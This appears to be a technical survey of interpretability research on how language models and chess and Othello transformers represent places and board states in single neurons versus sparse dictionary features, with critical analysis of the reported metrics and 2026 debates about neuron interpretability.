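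Wu and colleagues could read a linear map of 45 cities from all 17 models they tried, the largest of which had 72 billion parameters. To test single neurons, they fixed the neuron most selective for a concept at a high value, but this made the models' text worse without turning it to the concept. Adding a direction across the whole residual stream worked much better. When they added a direction for Paris, a neutral story began to mention the Eiffel Tower and remained fluent.

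Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, got a different result in Qwen2.5-7B. They looked for "entity cells", single MLP neurons that respond to one particular person, country or city. For each of 200 well-known names, they wrote several prompts, such as "The origin of…" and "The location of…", and scored every neuron by

(mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

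where z is the neuron's activation at the end of the name, relative to its normal range. A neuron scores well if it responds strongly and about equally in all the prompts. The best neuron was in the first six layers for 99% of the names.

For 131 of the 200 names, flipping the sign of the neuron's activation and increasing its size made the model lose facts about that name but left facts about other names mostly intact. Yona and colleagues then replaced the name in a question with "X", inserted an average vector for named entities at that position, and activated the original name's neuron. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the real name, a correct answer was among its top five predictions 63% of the time. The rate was under 2% with another name's neuron or with the average vector alone.

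The Llama-2 ablations lack a control like this comparison with the wrong neuron. The results differ less from those of Wu and colleagues than they seem to. Yona and colleagues tested only names whose neurons had passed the first experiment, started from an average entity instead of ordinary text, and chose the activation strength separately for each name, which they admit may make the results look better than they are. The effects were also weaker in the six other models they tested.

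An entity cell for Paris doesn't respond to Lyon, so it doesn't represent a coordinate, but it might still help build the model's map. The vector it writes could include a component in the latitude direction that matches Paris's latitude, along with other information about the city. If thousands of entity cells each do this for their own place, a probe later in the model can read latitude from what they write. A neuron in layer 20 could read the same direction even if no earlier neuron responded to latitude itself. A researcher could test this by projecting the output weights of the entity cells for cities onto a latitude probe and checking whether the results order the cities from south to north.

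## Square-selective units in chess transformers

In a chess transformer that reads move text, a neuron could in principle be active only when the player to move has a pawn on e4. Leela Chess Zero and Chessformer instead have one token per square and run the same neurons on all 64. A neuron that detects pawns in these models will be equally active at every square with a pawn, including e4.

### Chess-GPT and its board

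The best-known move-text model is Chess-GPT, which Karvonen trained in 2024 on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The smaller of its two versions has the same depth and width as Othello-GPT, and its 25 million parameters imply that it also has the same number of neurons. The larger version has sixteen layers. The smaller and larger versions made legal moves 99.6% and 99.8% of the time, respectively.

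A linear probe classified each square as one of 13 states: empty, or one of six piece types belonging to either player. It reached 99.1% accuracy on the smaller model and 99.6% on the larger one. Probes on untrained copies reached about 75%, presumably because many squares are empty and many pieces stay where they started for much of the game. The smaller model's representation of the board was most accurate at layer 6, while the larger model's didn't reach that point until layer 12. Karvonen had expected a model to compute the board state as early as possible and then use the remaining layers to choose a move.

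Pieces on their starting squares make selective neurons harder to identify. A rook often stays on a1 through the opening, so a neuron that is active early in the game will look like a detector for a rook on a1. Clock neurons in Othello can similarly be mistaken for detectors of edge squares. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) therefore leaves out pieces that haven't moved. Ignoring the starting arrangement and empty squares lowered the linear probe's F1 score only from 0.99 to 0.98. A sparse autoencoder trained on the residual stream after the first layer, where there is little board information, scored 0.01 with the same exclusions.

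The same study examines the board state only at the full stops in the game record, because the board state is unclear partway through a move such as "Nf3". In a model that processes one character at a time, a neuron might track the board at a full stop and do something unrelated at the "f".

### Mine, theirs, white and black

Karvonen followed Nanda and colleagues in labelling pieces as mine or theirs, but trained one set of probes on White's moves and another on Black's. Within each set, "mine" and "white" are either the same label or exact opposites, so the probes' high accuracy can't show which of the two the network uses. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* provides better evidence, reporting that linear probes on chess models worked only with mine/theirs labels, not with colour labels.

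That may not hold for every chess model. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, trained a 12-layer model on a notation that gives the start and end squares of each move. They labelled pieces white or black, and edits based on their linear probes still succeeded 88% of the time, judged by the probability of legal moves. Chess pieces never change colour, so representing them as "mine" and "theirs" has less advantage for a network than it does in Othello. The two models also differ in size, notation and training data, any of which could matter.

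To test whether Chess-GPT uses its board, Karvonen found a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted the probe's vector for it, for example "my pawn on C2", without changing the game record. If the edit works, the model should choose moves that are legal with the piece gone. Over 5,000 positions, 92.0% of the larger model's moves were legal on that board, compared with 40.5% without the edit. In the smaller model, editing a single layer worked best in the middle of the network, with 85.5% legal moves for the fifth layer, 42.5% for the last and 7.7% for the first. The unedited model scored 41.0%, so editing the first layer seems to reduce the share of legal moves.

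Deleting the pawn on C2 also made the other pawns less distinct in the probe's reading, which could happen if the squares share directions. They may have to share them. By the same count as in Othello, a square with 13 states uses 12 directions, so a full set of independent directions would need

12 × 64 = 768

dimensions, and the stream has 512. Ruling out pawns on the first and last rows lowers the total only to 736. The Othello board needs at most 124.

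Davis and colleagues found a regularity that would save space. In their model, the probe's vector for a piece is roughly the sum of one vector for its type and another for its colour, so "white knight" is "white" plus "knight". Each square then needs about seven dimensions instead of twelve, or 448 for the board. That would fit into Chess-GPT's stream but leave little room for anything else. (Their own model has a wider stream, of 768 numbers.)

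All this evidence is about the distributed board, since neither Karvonen nor Davis and colleagues analysed single neurons. Mei, in *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations*, proposed an algorithm by which a move-text model computes the board, which is closer to the circuit tracing in Othello. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a survey of the neurons in such a model. The probes give a direction for each piece on each square, so a researcher could compare these directions with the neurons' weights, as Nanda did for L5N1393.

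### The same neuron on 64 squares

Giving each square its own token lets one neuron detect the same pattern on any square. Suppose White, to move, has a pawn on e4 and Black has a knight on d5. An attention head can copy "one of my pawns attacks this square" into the d5 token, and a neuron there can combine it with "an opponent's piece is here". If the pawn is on b4 and the knight on a5, the same neuron is active at a5. The neuron is still an AND gate, but it applies to any pawn capture. Othello-GPT needs separate neurons for each target square.

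Chessformer's tokens start without a label for their square. The network adds location information through attention, using a bias for each pair of squares that it adjusts to the chess position. Monroe and colleagues found that these biases mostly capture the geometry of the board. They vary a lot between squares but stay fairly similar across positions.

Much of the connecting of squares therefore happens in the attention heads. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) reports that most heads in its Leela-type models follow the movement of one kind of piece, even after that piece has left the board. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* reports a smaller share in one Leela network, where 78 of 360 heads follow knights, bishops or rooks. Some later work on single units also examines heads. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a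 Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes a study of one head that suppresses aimless knight moves in a small Chessformer model.

Information about a move tends to be stored at the squares involved in it. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* tested this in Leela by replacing the activations at one square at a time in chess puzzles. At layer 10, replacing them at the square where the third move of the best line would end lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. The largest effect among the squares with no special role averaged 0.55. The architecture forces some of this localization in the last layer, because a move's score depends only on the tokens for its start and end squares, but it doesn't force any in the middle layers.

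### How three players rated Leela's neurons

The main evidence on raw neurons in a chess transformer comes from Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They studied BT4, a 15-layer Leela network that represents each square with 1,024 numbers. Three chess players scored its MLP neurons and two kinds of sparse dictionary features from 1 to 5. Transcoder features come from a dictionary trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output, and attention features come from a similar replacement for the attention heads.

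| Unit | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | 2.05 | 1.45 |
| Transcoder features | 4.15 | 2.25 |
| Sparse attention features | 3.73 | 2.54 |

Consistency here means how well the squares that activate a unit seem to fit together. Only three people scored the units, and their chess ratings ranged from above 1,000 to above 2,100, the level of a strong club player. The study gives just the average scores, so it isn't clear how far the three agreed. The two-point gap between neurons and transcoder features is probably too large to be explained by the choice of raters. The gap between transcoder and attention features is much less certain, especially as the raters didn't see which other squares fed into each attention feature.

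For some of the features, Lin, Jin and colleagues also wrote a rule and checked it with a program. They counted a feature as active on a square if its activation there exceeded 10% of its maximum. Here are six of their examples, with layers counted from 0.

| Where the feature is active | Layer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| On an opponent's knight | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| On an opponent's piece that my pawn can capture | 6 | 97.0% | 86.6% |
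| On squares my bishop can reach (attention feature) | 8 | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Where the model's preferred move ends | 14 | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| Where the model's preferred move starts | 14 | 88.0% | 1.7% |
| On my rook or queen when a check will cost me the piece | 3 | 71.5% | 11.6% |

The knight feature is perfect but only repeats the input. The pawn-capture feature is more interesting because it depends on at least two squares and works across the chessboard. None of the features Lin, Jin and colleagues list is tied to a fixed square such as e4.

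They attribute the low recall of some features to splitting, where several features divide up what a person would call one concept. That could explain the feature for starting squares, which might respond to only one type of move. But low recall could also mean that the rule misdescribes what the feature responds to. The examples were selected from about 246,000 transcoder features and as many attention features, so they can't show how common such clear cases are.

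In one experiment, Lin, Jin and colleagues changed a general feature at a single square. White could checkmate immediately by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, but BT4 gave this move a probability of only 28.8%. When they set the "my pawn" feature to zero only at g2, the probability rose to 90.6%, close to the 91.7% that resulted from taking the g2 pawn off the board. Karvonen had deleted a pawn from Chess-GPT by subtracting a direction specific to C2. In BT4, the direction was the same for every pawn, and the choice of token determined which pawn was deleted. The experiment covered a single position and used a transcoder feature, so it doesn't show that any raw neuron has such an effect.

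### Features with an address in Chessformer

Monroe and colleagues used the square tokens to make features easier to interpret. They trained a transcoder on two middle layers of an early version of Maia-3, a Chessformer model that predicts human moves, and looked for the squares where each feature was most active. Some features made little sense from a list of boards but became clear once the researchers could see the active square. For example, a board with a pinned knight contains many other things, so it helps to know that the activation is on the knight.

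The annotations cover the first 20 features in each layer. The order of features is arbitrary, so this sample is fairer than a hand-picked one. Six features are marked as not interpretable and a seventh as not fully interpretable. One of the others responds to an enemy knight pinned by a bishop, and another to a square from which the player's knight could give check.

A few units do depend on where the square is. One responds in the opening to b3, b6, f3 or f6 when no pawn supports the square. Another responds to the player's king on its starting square, or to an adjacent square if the king has castled. So units in a square-token model can be selective for location, although the reported cases also depend on what is happening there. Monroe and colleagues don't give precision or recall for these descriptions, and they chose the two layers partly because they seemed the easiest to interpret.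 They also didn't rate the raw neurons, so the sample isn't evidence for or against the low scores in BT4.

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another strong chess network, which has 270 million parameters and reads the board as text with a token for each square. They looked for small sets of "neurons" that identify concepts such as control of the centre. These "neurons" are entries of the 1,024-number vector between layers, not MLP neurons, so the results give less information about single neurons than the term might suggest. For pawn play in the centre, the sparse sets were 85.7% accurate, compared with 81.8% for ordinary logistic regression. The test used only 1,500 standard chess positions across all concepts, and a sparse probe is less able to memorise them, so its higher accuracy doesn't show that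 the concept is concentrated in a few entries.

*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* reports that a linear probe can also detect pins against the king in this network, much better than a probe on the raw board or an untrained network. Changing the activations along the probe's direction altered the network's evaluation of the position, but two control experiments make it less clear that this effect reflects how the network handles pins.

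### Why Othello's neurons look cleaner

Some of the contrast between Othello and chess may come from how researchers measured it. The Othello surveys counted the neurons that match a rule, while the BT4 study averaged ratings over neurons. In Othello-GPT, 4% of neurons matched a group of patterns almost exactly. If the same share of BT4's neurons were perfectly consistent and scored 5, the rest could average 1.93 and the overall average would still be 2.05. Both networks could therefore have a similar share of neurons that follow a pattern very closely, despite BT4's low average.

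Nanda's mine/theirs labels and the decision trees of Singh and colleagues also helped researchers interpret Othello neurons, while the chess players had to spot a pattern by eye. Fitting decision trees to BT4's neurons, with facts about each square and its neighbours as input, would make the comparison fairer.

If a real difference remains, the task may explain it. Othello-GPT only has to predict which moves are legal, and one straight line of discs is enough to make a move legal. Legality is less local in chess, where a piece may be unable to move because it shields its king from an attacker on the far side of the board. Strong or human-like play requires much more than legality. Chess-GPT also represents the players' skill. A linear probe distinguished players rated below 1,550 from those above 2,050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network. Neurons that contribute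 to several such judgements may not match any short rule.

Researchers have tested part of this explanation, but only for the distributed board. Karvonen notes that Nanda and colleagues got poor results with their linear methods on the Othello model trained on human games. Chess-GPT also learned from human games, about 120 times as many, and its board can be read almost perfectly. Training on human games therefore doesn't prevent a model from forming a clear linear representation of the board, at least with enough data. No one has tested whether it makes the neurons messier. Training a chess model on random legal games would show whether the rules alone produce clean neurons.

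Spare capacity is another possible explanation. Each layer of Othello-GPT has four neurons per residual stream dimension. Monroe and colleagues describe a Leela network with the same depth and width as BT4 that has only 1,536 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per dimension, and must play chess at a very high level with them. The Leela network shares neurons across squares, which greatly reduces how many it needs, so the raw counts exaggerate the difference. Even so, there is more pressure for each of its neurons to do several jobs. Training Othello networks of different widths on the same games and counting the clean neurons in each would test this explanation directly, but nobody seems to have done so.

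The input may also matter. Monroe and colleagues argue that square tokens can specialise, whereas move-text models seem to rebuild the whole board at every token. Their largest Maia-3 model predicted human moves better than a move-text model more than four times its size (57.1% against 55.7%). This is evidence about efficiency, but the two models differ in more than their input, and Monroe and colleagues didn't compare their neurons.

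The smaller Chess-GPT would be a good first test, because it matches Othello-GPT in depth, width and number of neurons and also takes moves as input. If many of its neurons followed short rules about the board, neither chess nor human games could be the main reason for BT4's low ratings. If few did, the input design couldn't be the whole explanation. Dropout would still differ, since Karvonen trained Chess-GPT without it and Othello-GPT had it. An Othello transformer with one token per square would isolate the effect of the input more directly, if it were trained on the same random games.

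## Neurons compared with features found by sparse dictionaries

Players rated the features of a sparse dictionary for the BT4 chess network as much more consistent than the network's neurons. One explanation, and the main reason researchers turned to dictionaries, is that each neuron mixes several features, which a dictionary can separate. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If position-selective neurons are mixtures too, a survey of neurons would make the network's handling of the board look messier than it is. By late 2026, however, several researchers were arguing that neurons had been a good unit of study all along.

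### How a sparse dictionary works

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a vector x from the residual stream as a sum of a few learned directions:

f = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

x̂ = D f + c

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of f is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of D is that feature's direction, with length 1. E, D, b and c are learned. In the standard version, training minimises

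‖x − x̂‖ + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises activation, so most features stay at zero on any given input. There are usually more features than dimensions.

A transcoder has a similar form but a different target. It takes the input of an MLP layer, x′, and has to stand in for that layer's output. Zhang used this version:

zᵢ = (E x′ + b)ᵢ

hᵢ = zᵢ if zᵢ > θᵢ, and 0 otherwise

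ŷ = D h + c

where θᵢ is a threshold that the transcoder learns for each feature.

An MLP layer has almost the same formula as a sparse dictionary. A transcoder is essentially a wider MLP with a penalty on activity, so its features can be compared directly with neurons. An autoencoder's features represent what the residual stream contains, regardless of which component wrote it, and are more like probe directions.

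### Why a dictionary can miss a square

In an early test on Othello, sparse autoencoders recovered only 9 of 180 board-state features (5%), according to a 2024 report by Robert Aizi that Du and colleagues cite. Linear probes can read the state of almost every square, so the information was available in the residual stream.

The sparsity penalty may be part of the reason. Suppose "C3 is theirs" and "D3 is theirs" have perpendicular directions, each with a coordinate of 1 when the statement is true. If the dictionary has a separate feature for each, the penalty on boards where both are true is proportional to 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature that points halfway between the two directions gives the same reconstruction on those boards with an activation of √2 ≈ 1.41. Training therefore favours combined features for squares that often have the same owner. Neighbouring squares often do, because one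 capture can turn over a whole line.

Suppose C3 is theirs on 1,000 boards, and D3 is also theirs on 600 of them. The dictionary has a combined feature that is active on those 600 boards and a C3 feature that is active on the other 400. Both have a precision of 1 for "C3 is theirs", but their recalls are 0.6 and 0.4, so their F1 scores are 0.75 and 0.57. Neither is a good detector of C3, although together they identify all 1,000 boards.

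*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* introduced two metrics that treat this case differently. Both count a feature as on when its activation exceeds some fraction of its maximum. Coverage takes the best F1 score of any single feature for each board property, then averages over the properties. C3 would contribute 0.75. Board reconstruction first uses 1,000 games to find every feature with a precision of at least 0.95 for some property. On another 1,000 games, it then predicts that a property is true whenever any of its features is on. C3 would score 1. A dictionary could therefore have few single-square detectors and still allow a nearly complete reconstruction of the board.

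The properties were the 128 combinations of owner and square in Othello, and the 768 combinations of piece and square plus a list of strategic properties in chess. The researchers trained more than 500 autoencoders for each game on the residual stream after the sixth layer, and used the metrics to compare four training methods.

Both metrics need only a list of activations, so they would also work for raw neurons. L5N1393 would do badly on coverage, because D1 is theirs on many boards that lack the neuron's pattern. It would do better on reconstruction, because a high activation almost guarantees that D1 is theirs and E2 is mine. A layer of such neurons might reconstruct much of the board, though it would miss discs that aren't on any line that makes a move legal. An autoencoder's score is evidence that neurons are the wrong unit only if it is clearly higher than the neurons' score.

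Some of the chess features weren't tied to a square. One was active when a rook posed an immediate threat, wherever the rook stood. The network computes this from move text, and each neuron has one value at each token, so many position-selective neurons, each detecting the threat in one part of the board, could all write the same direction and produce a feature that isn't position-selective.

### Corners, edges and stable discs

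Du and colleagues trained autoencoders on every layer of their Othello network and scored the features by AUROC, the probability that a feature is more active on a random board with some property than on a random board without it. Chance is 0.5. For each of ten training runs, they took the 50 best features with an AUROC above 0.7 for the state of some square and counted which squares appeared. In the first layer these were mostly corners and edges, and in the second and fourth layers the centre appeared as well.

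They contrast these clear maps with the scattered ones they got by counting neurons whose cosine similarity to a probe was above 0.2. But the autoencoder maps show the best 50 features, chosen by their activations, while the neuron maps include every neuron whose weights pass a low threshold. A fair comparison would rank the neurons by AUROC too.

Du and colleagues also looked for features that track stable discs, meaning discs that can't be flipped again. In the second layer, feature 917 has an AUROC of 0.95 for a stable disc in the top right corner. For the next five squares down the right-hand edge, the AUROC falls steadily from 0.91 to 0.85. The feature may simply detect that the corner is full. Du and colleagues count an edge disc as stable only if it is next to another stable disc, so stability tends to spread along an edge from the corner. A corner detector would therefore predict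 stability less well for squares further from the corner.

Feature 349 is harder to interpret as position-selective because its AUROC in the fourth layer is above 0.8 for 26 squares, including some on all four edges. A feature that follows the stage of the game could do the same. The invented clock neuron in the survey section was on for 80% of the boards where its square was full and off for 90% of the others. For a neuron that is only on or off, AUROC is the average of these two rates, or 0.85. If the square is a corner, any disc there is stable, so this neuron would look like a stability detector. Du and colleagues suggest that their stability features may be combinations of simpler ones, such as full corners and edges. Their results also differed between their two runs.

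### Dictionaries for a 6×6 board

Zhang's thesis has the most detailed results for individual dictionary features in Othello. Each layer of the 6×6 network has 512 neurons, and Zhang trained a transcoder with 8,192 features to replace each MLP. Most of these features never activated. In layer 0, 543 features activated at least once, and an average of 13.6 were active per move. In layer 5, the last layer, these figures rose to 3,151 and 227.9. Zhang also trained an autoencoder on the residual stream after each layer. The table shows the share of analysed features that a decision tree could predict with a given F1 score.

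| Layer | Transcoder, F1 > 0.99 | Transcoder, F1 > 0.90 | Autoencoder, F1 > 0.99 | Autoencoder, F1 > 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.1% | 84.9% | 35.8% | 50.2% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 75.7% | 28.2% | 61.1% |
| 2 | 10.4% | 67.5% | 20.7% | 63.8% |
| 3 | 4.9% | 48.7% | 15.4% | 63.5% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 57.6% | 10.2% | 59.1% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 70.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% |

Zhang concludes that early layers encode simple facts and later layers form complex, distributed representations. The results at the strict threshold support this, but those at the looser one don't show a steady decline. The transcoder's share is lowest in layer 3 and rises to 70.8% in layer 5. Zhang notes that most of the layer-5 rules come from deep trees that a person couldn't really follow.

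Many layer-0 features represent a single move. On one board, Zhang swapped the activations of the features for "the latest move was 32" and "the latest move was 18" (squares are numbered 0 to 35). The probability of moves that were legal only after move 32 fell from 12.7% to 0.2%, and the probability of the move that was legal only after move 18 rose from 0.05% to 14.1%. Othello-GPT also has raw layer-0 neurons that detect a move to one square, so a dictionary and the neurons may give much the same units at this depth.

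One feature in layer 4 is active when the opponent owns one particular square, and the neuron surveys didn't report anything like it. A decision tree with one split describes this feature with an F1 score of 0.959. But the dictionaries don't have one feature per square. For the square that Zhang edited using the layer-4 autoencoder, ten features had rules involving the opponent's disc. Setting all ten to zero raised the probability of moves that would be legal only without the disc from 20.0% to 34.1%. Setting an unrelated feature to zero raised it only to 20.4%.

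The dictionaries kept the network's accuracy above 99.2%, and Zhang argues that any features without a clear rule must therefore reflect the network itself and not poor training. The loss function makes this less certain:

L = prediction loss + λ · (number of active features)

The training loss has no term for matching the MLP's output. A transcoder could therefore compute the right moves in a different way, and some of its features might describe that method instead of the original computation. The dictionary can also contain duplicate features, and one feature for a nearly full board had 29 duplicates.

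### Do mixed neurons explain the lower scores?

Zhang's case for blaming polysemantic neurons compares an R² of about 0.8 for Singh and colleagues' trees with F1 scores above 0.99 for sparse features. But F1 only measures how well a rule predicts when a unit is on, while R² also depends on how well it predicts the size of the activation. For example, a unit might be on for 10% of boards, with an activation of 1 on half of those and 5 on the other half. A rule that predicts exactly when the unit is on has an F1 score of 1. If the rule predicts the average activation of 3 whenever the unit is on, its R² is only 0.67, below Singh and colleagues' cutoff. A better comparison would have used Singh and colleagues' F1 scores for trees that predicted only "on" or "off".

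Zhang's choice of boards probably raised the F1 scores as well. Before fitting each tree, Zhang sampled about equal numbers of boards with the feature on and off. If a rule catches 99% of the "on" boards and gives a false alarm on 1% of the "off" boards, its precision and F1 score on a balanced sample are both 0.99. But on average, 13.6 of the 543 layer-0 features are on at each move, so an average feature is on for 2.5% of moves. At that rate, 250 of 10,000 boards would have the feature on. The rule would find about 248 of them and give about 98 false alarms, for a precision of 0.72 and an F1 score of 0.83. If Zhang's validation boards were also balanced, many features with scores near 0.99 would have noticeably lower scores in ordinary play.

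Raw neurons can also score above 0.99. Lin and colleagues found that 7% of the neurons in the second half of Othello-GPT match a group of board patterns this well. In the second half of Zhang's network, 119 of 4,376 transcoder features (2.7%) match this well. These results show that neuron scores have no general ceiling below 0.99, but not that neurons are cleaner than features, because the networks and rules differ.

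Zhang's results suggest that low scores can also come from missing concepts. For 13.1% of transcoder features and 20.0% of autoencoder features, neither a single tree nor a forest of 100 trees reached an F1 score of 0.9. Zhang concludes that the list of about 700 facts lacked the concepts needed to describe these features. Singh and colleagues used smaller trees and an even shorter list of facts, so missing concepts could have lowered their neurons' scores at least as much as mixed meanings did.

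The two studies also found opposite trends with depth. Singh and colleagues' best-described neurons are in layers 5 and 6 of eight, while Zhang's cleanest features are in layer 0. Part of this difference may come from the lists of facts they used, since Zhang's included each of the last six moves and Singh and colleagues' included only the latest one. Early layers mostly collect past moves, so the longer list suits them better. In the last layer, Zhang's strict scores are lowest, and simple rules also describe Singh and colleagues' neurons badly.

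Zhang fitted trees only to dictionary features. Fitting the same trees to the 512 neurons in each layer of the 6×6 network, on the same boards, would test the claim directly. The chess players' ratings for BT4 are stronger evidence for dictionaries in this respect, because the same players rated neurons and features from the same network.

### The case for neurons in 2026

In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the classic examples of superposition, including one that Cammarata had helped to publish. After ordinary improvements to the Inception network's architecture, with no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated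 things. The region neurons in CLIP seem to follow the same pattern, since the one for Europe sometimes covers the United Kingdom.

For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Gated neurons like those in Llama-2 can have large positive or negative activations, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate pole. If a neuron's poles were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main job per pole, but the two jobs could differ, so the 90% figure is not the share of neurons with a single meaning. The figure comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata says it depends on how far one looks into weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

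A companion paper from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested a different Qwen model more formally. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote a short description of each neuron, and a second model used these descriptions to tell text that activated the neuron from random text 95% of the time. Random text is an easy comparison, though, because a description such as "European cities" would pass even if the neuron responded only to Italian ones.

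A neuron can also be judged by its output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and it adds "John" in both cases. It would look polysemantic if judged only by what activates it. Similarly, an Othello neuron that detects both a diagonal and a row leading to C0 promotes only one move.

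*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons were as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, and introduced a method for tracing circuits directly through neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that single neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but that the neurons' output vectors steered a model about as well as trained methods did. A neuron that tracks latitude less accurately than a probe could therefore still be useful for changing a model's predictions.

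In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a reply to the Goodfire work, inneratom-ai questions how far Goodfire's sparsity result generalises. For 23 open models, inneratom-ai measured how many neurons each model needs on each token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest of Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Inneratom-ai had not yet tested the estimate that most poles have one main job, and these results don't contradict it, because a prediction can depend on hundreds of thousands of neurons even if each is easy to describe.

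A network can also have clean neurons and still have superposition elsewhere. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that a typical model compresses features into overlapping directions in the residual stream but not among its neurons. Linsefors's reasons are that compression is more necessary in the stream and that overlap everywhere would cause too much interference. The Othello evidence is at least consistent with this view, since the squares share dimensions in the stream while many neurons detect exact patterns.

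### What the new figures leave open about maps

The 2026 percentages cover neurons of every kind, so space neurons could be an exception without noticeably changing them. For example, 100 messy space neurons would be only 0.03% of the neurons in the smallest Llama-2. The examples do include places. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. But a neuron that identifies Colorado doesn't necessarily track the state's location.

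Counting a neuron's positive and negative poles separately could also hide a coordinate. Suppose a neuron has a strong positive activation for places far to the east and a strong negative one for places far to the west. An audit would list two clean poles, "East Asia" and "the American West", without showing that they are opposite ends of one scale. The evidence for that scale would be the weak activations in between, which should rise steadily from west to east. Tigges and colleagues' test removes most weak activations, so repeating it with a longitude probe would show whether the model's map survives without them.

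Cammarata reports that a neuron's weak activations usually involve things related to its main subject. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. A neuron for Italy might likewise respond weakly to Greece. Cammarata would probably interpret that as a by-product of the neuron representing Italy, but Gurnee and Tegmark's "hierarchical mesh" of overlapping patches also predicts it. A researcher could distinguish the two explanations by checking whether the weak activations follow distance or cultural similarity, for example by comparing the neuron's responses to nearby Tunisia and to Italian-speaking communities in Argentina.
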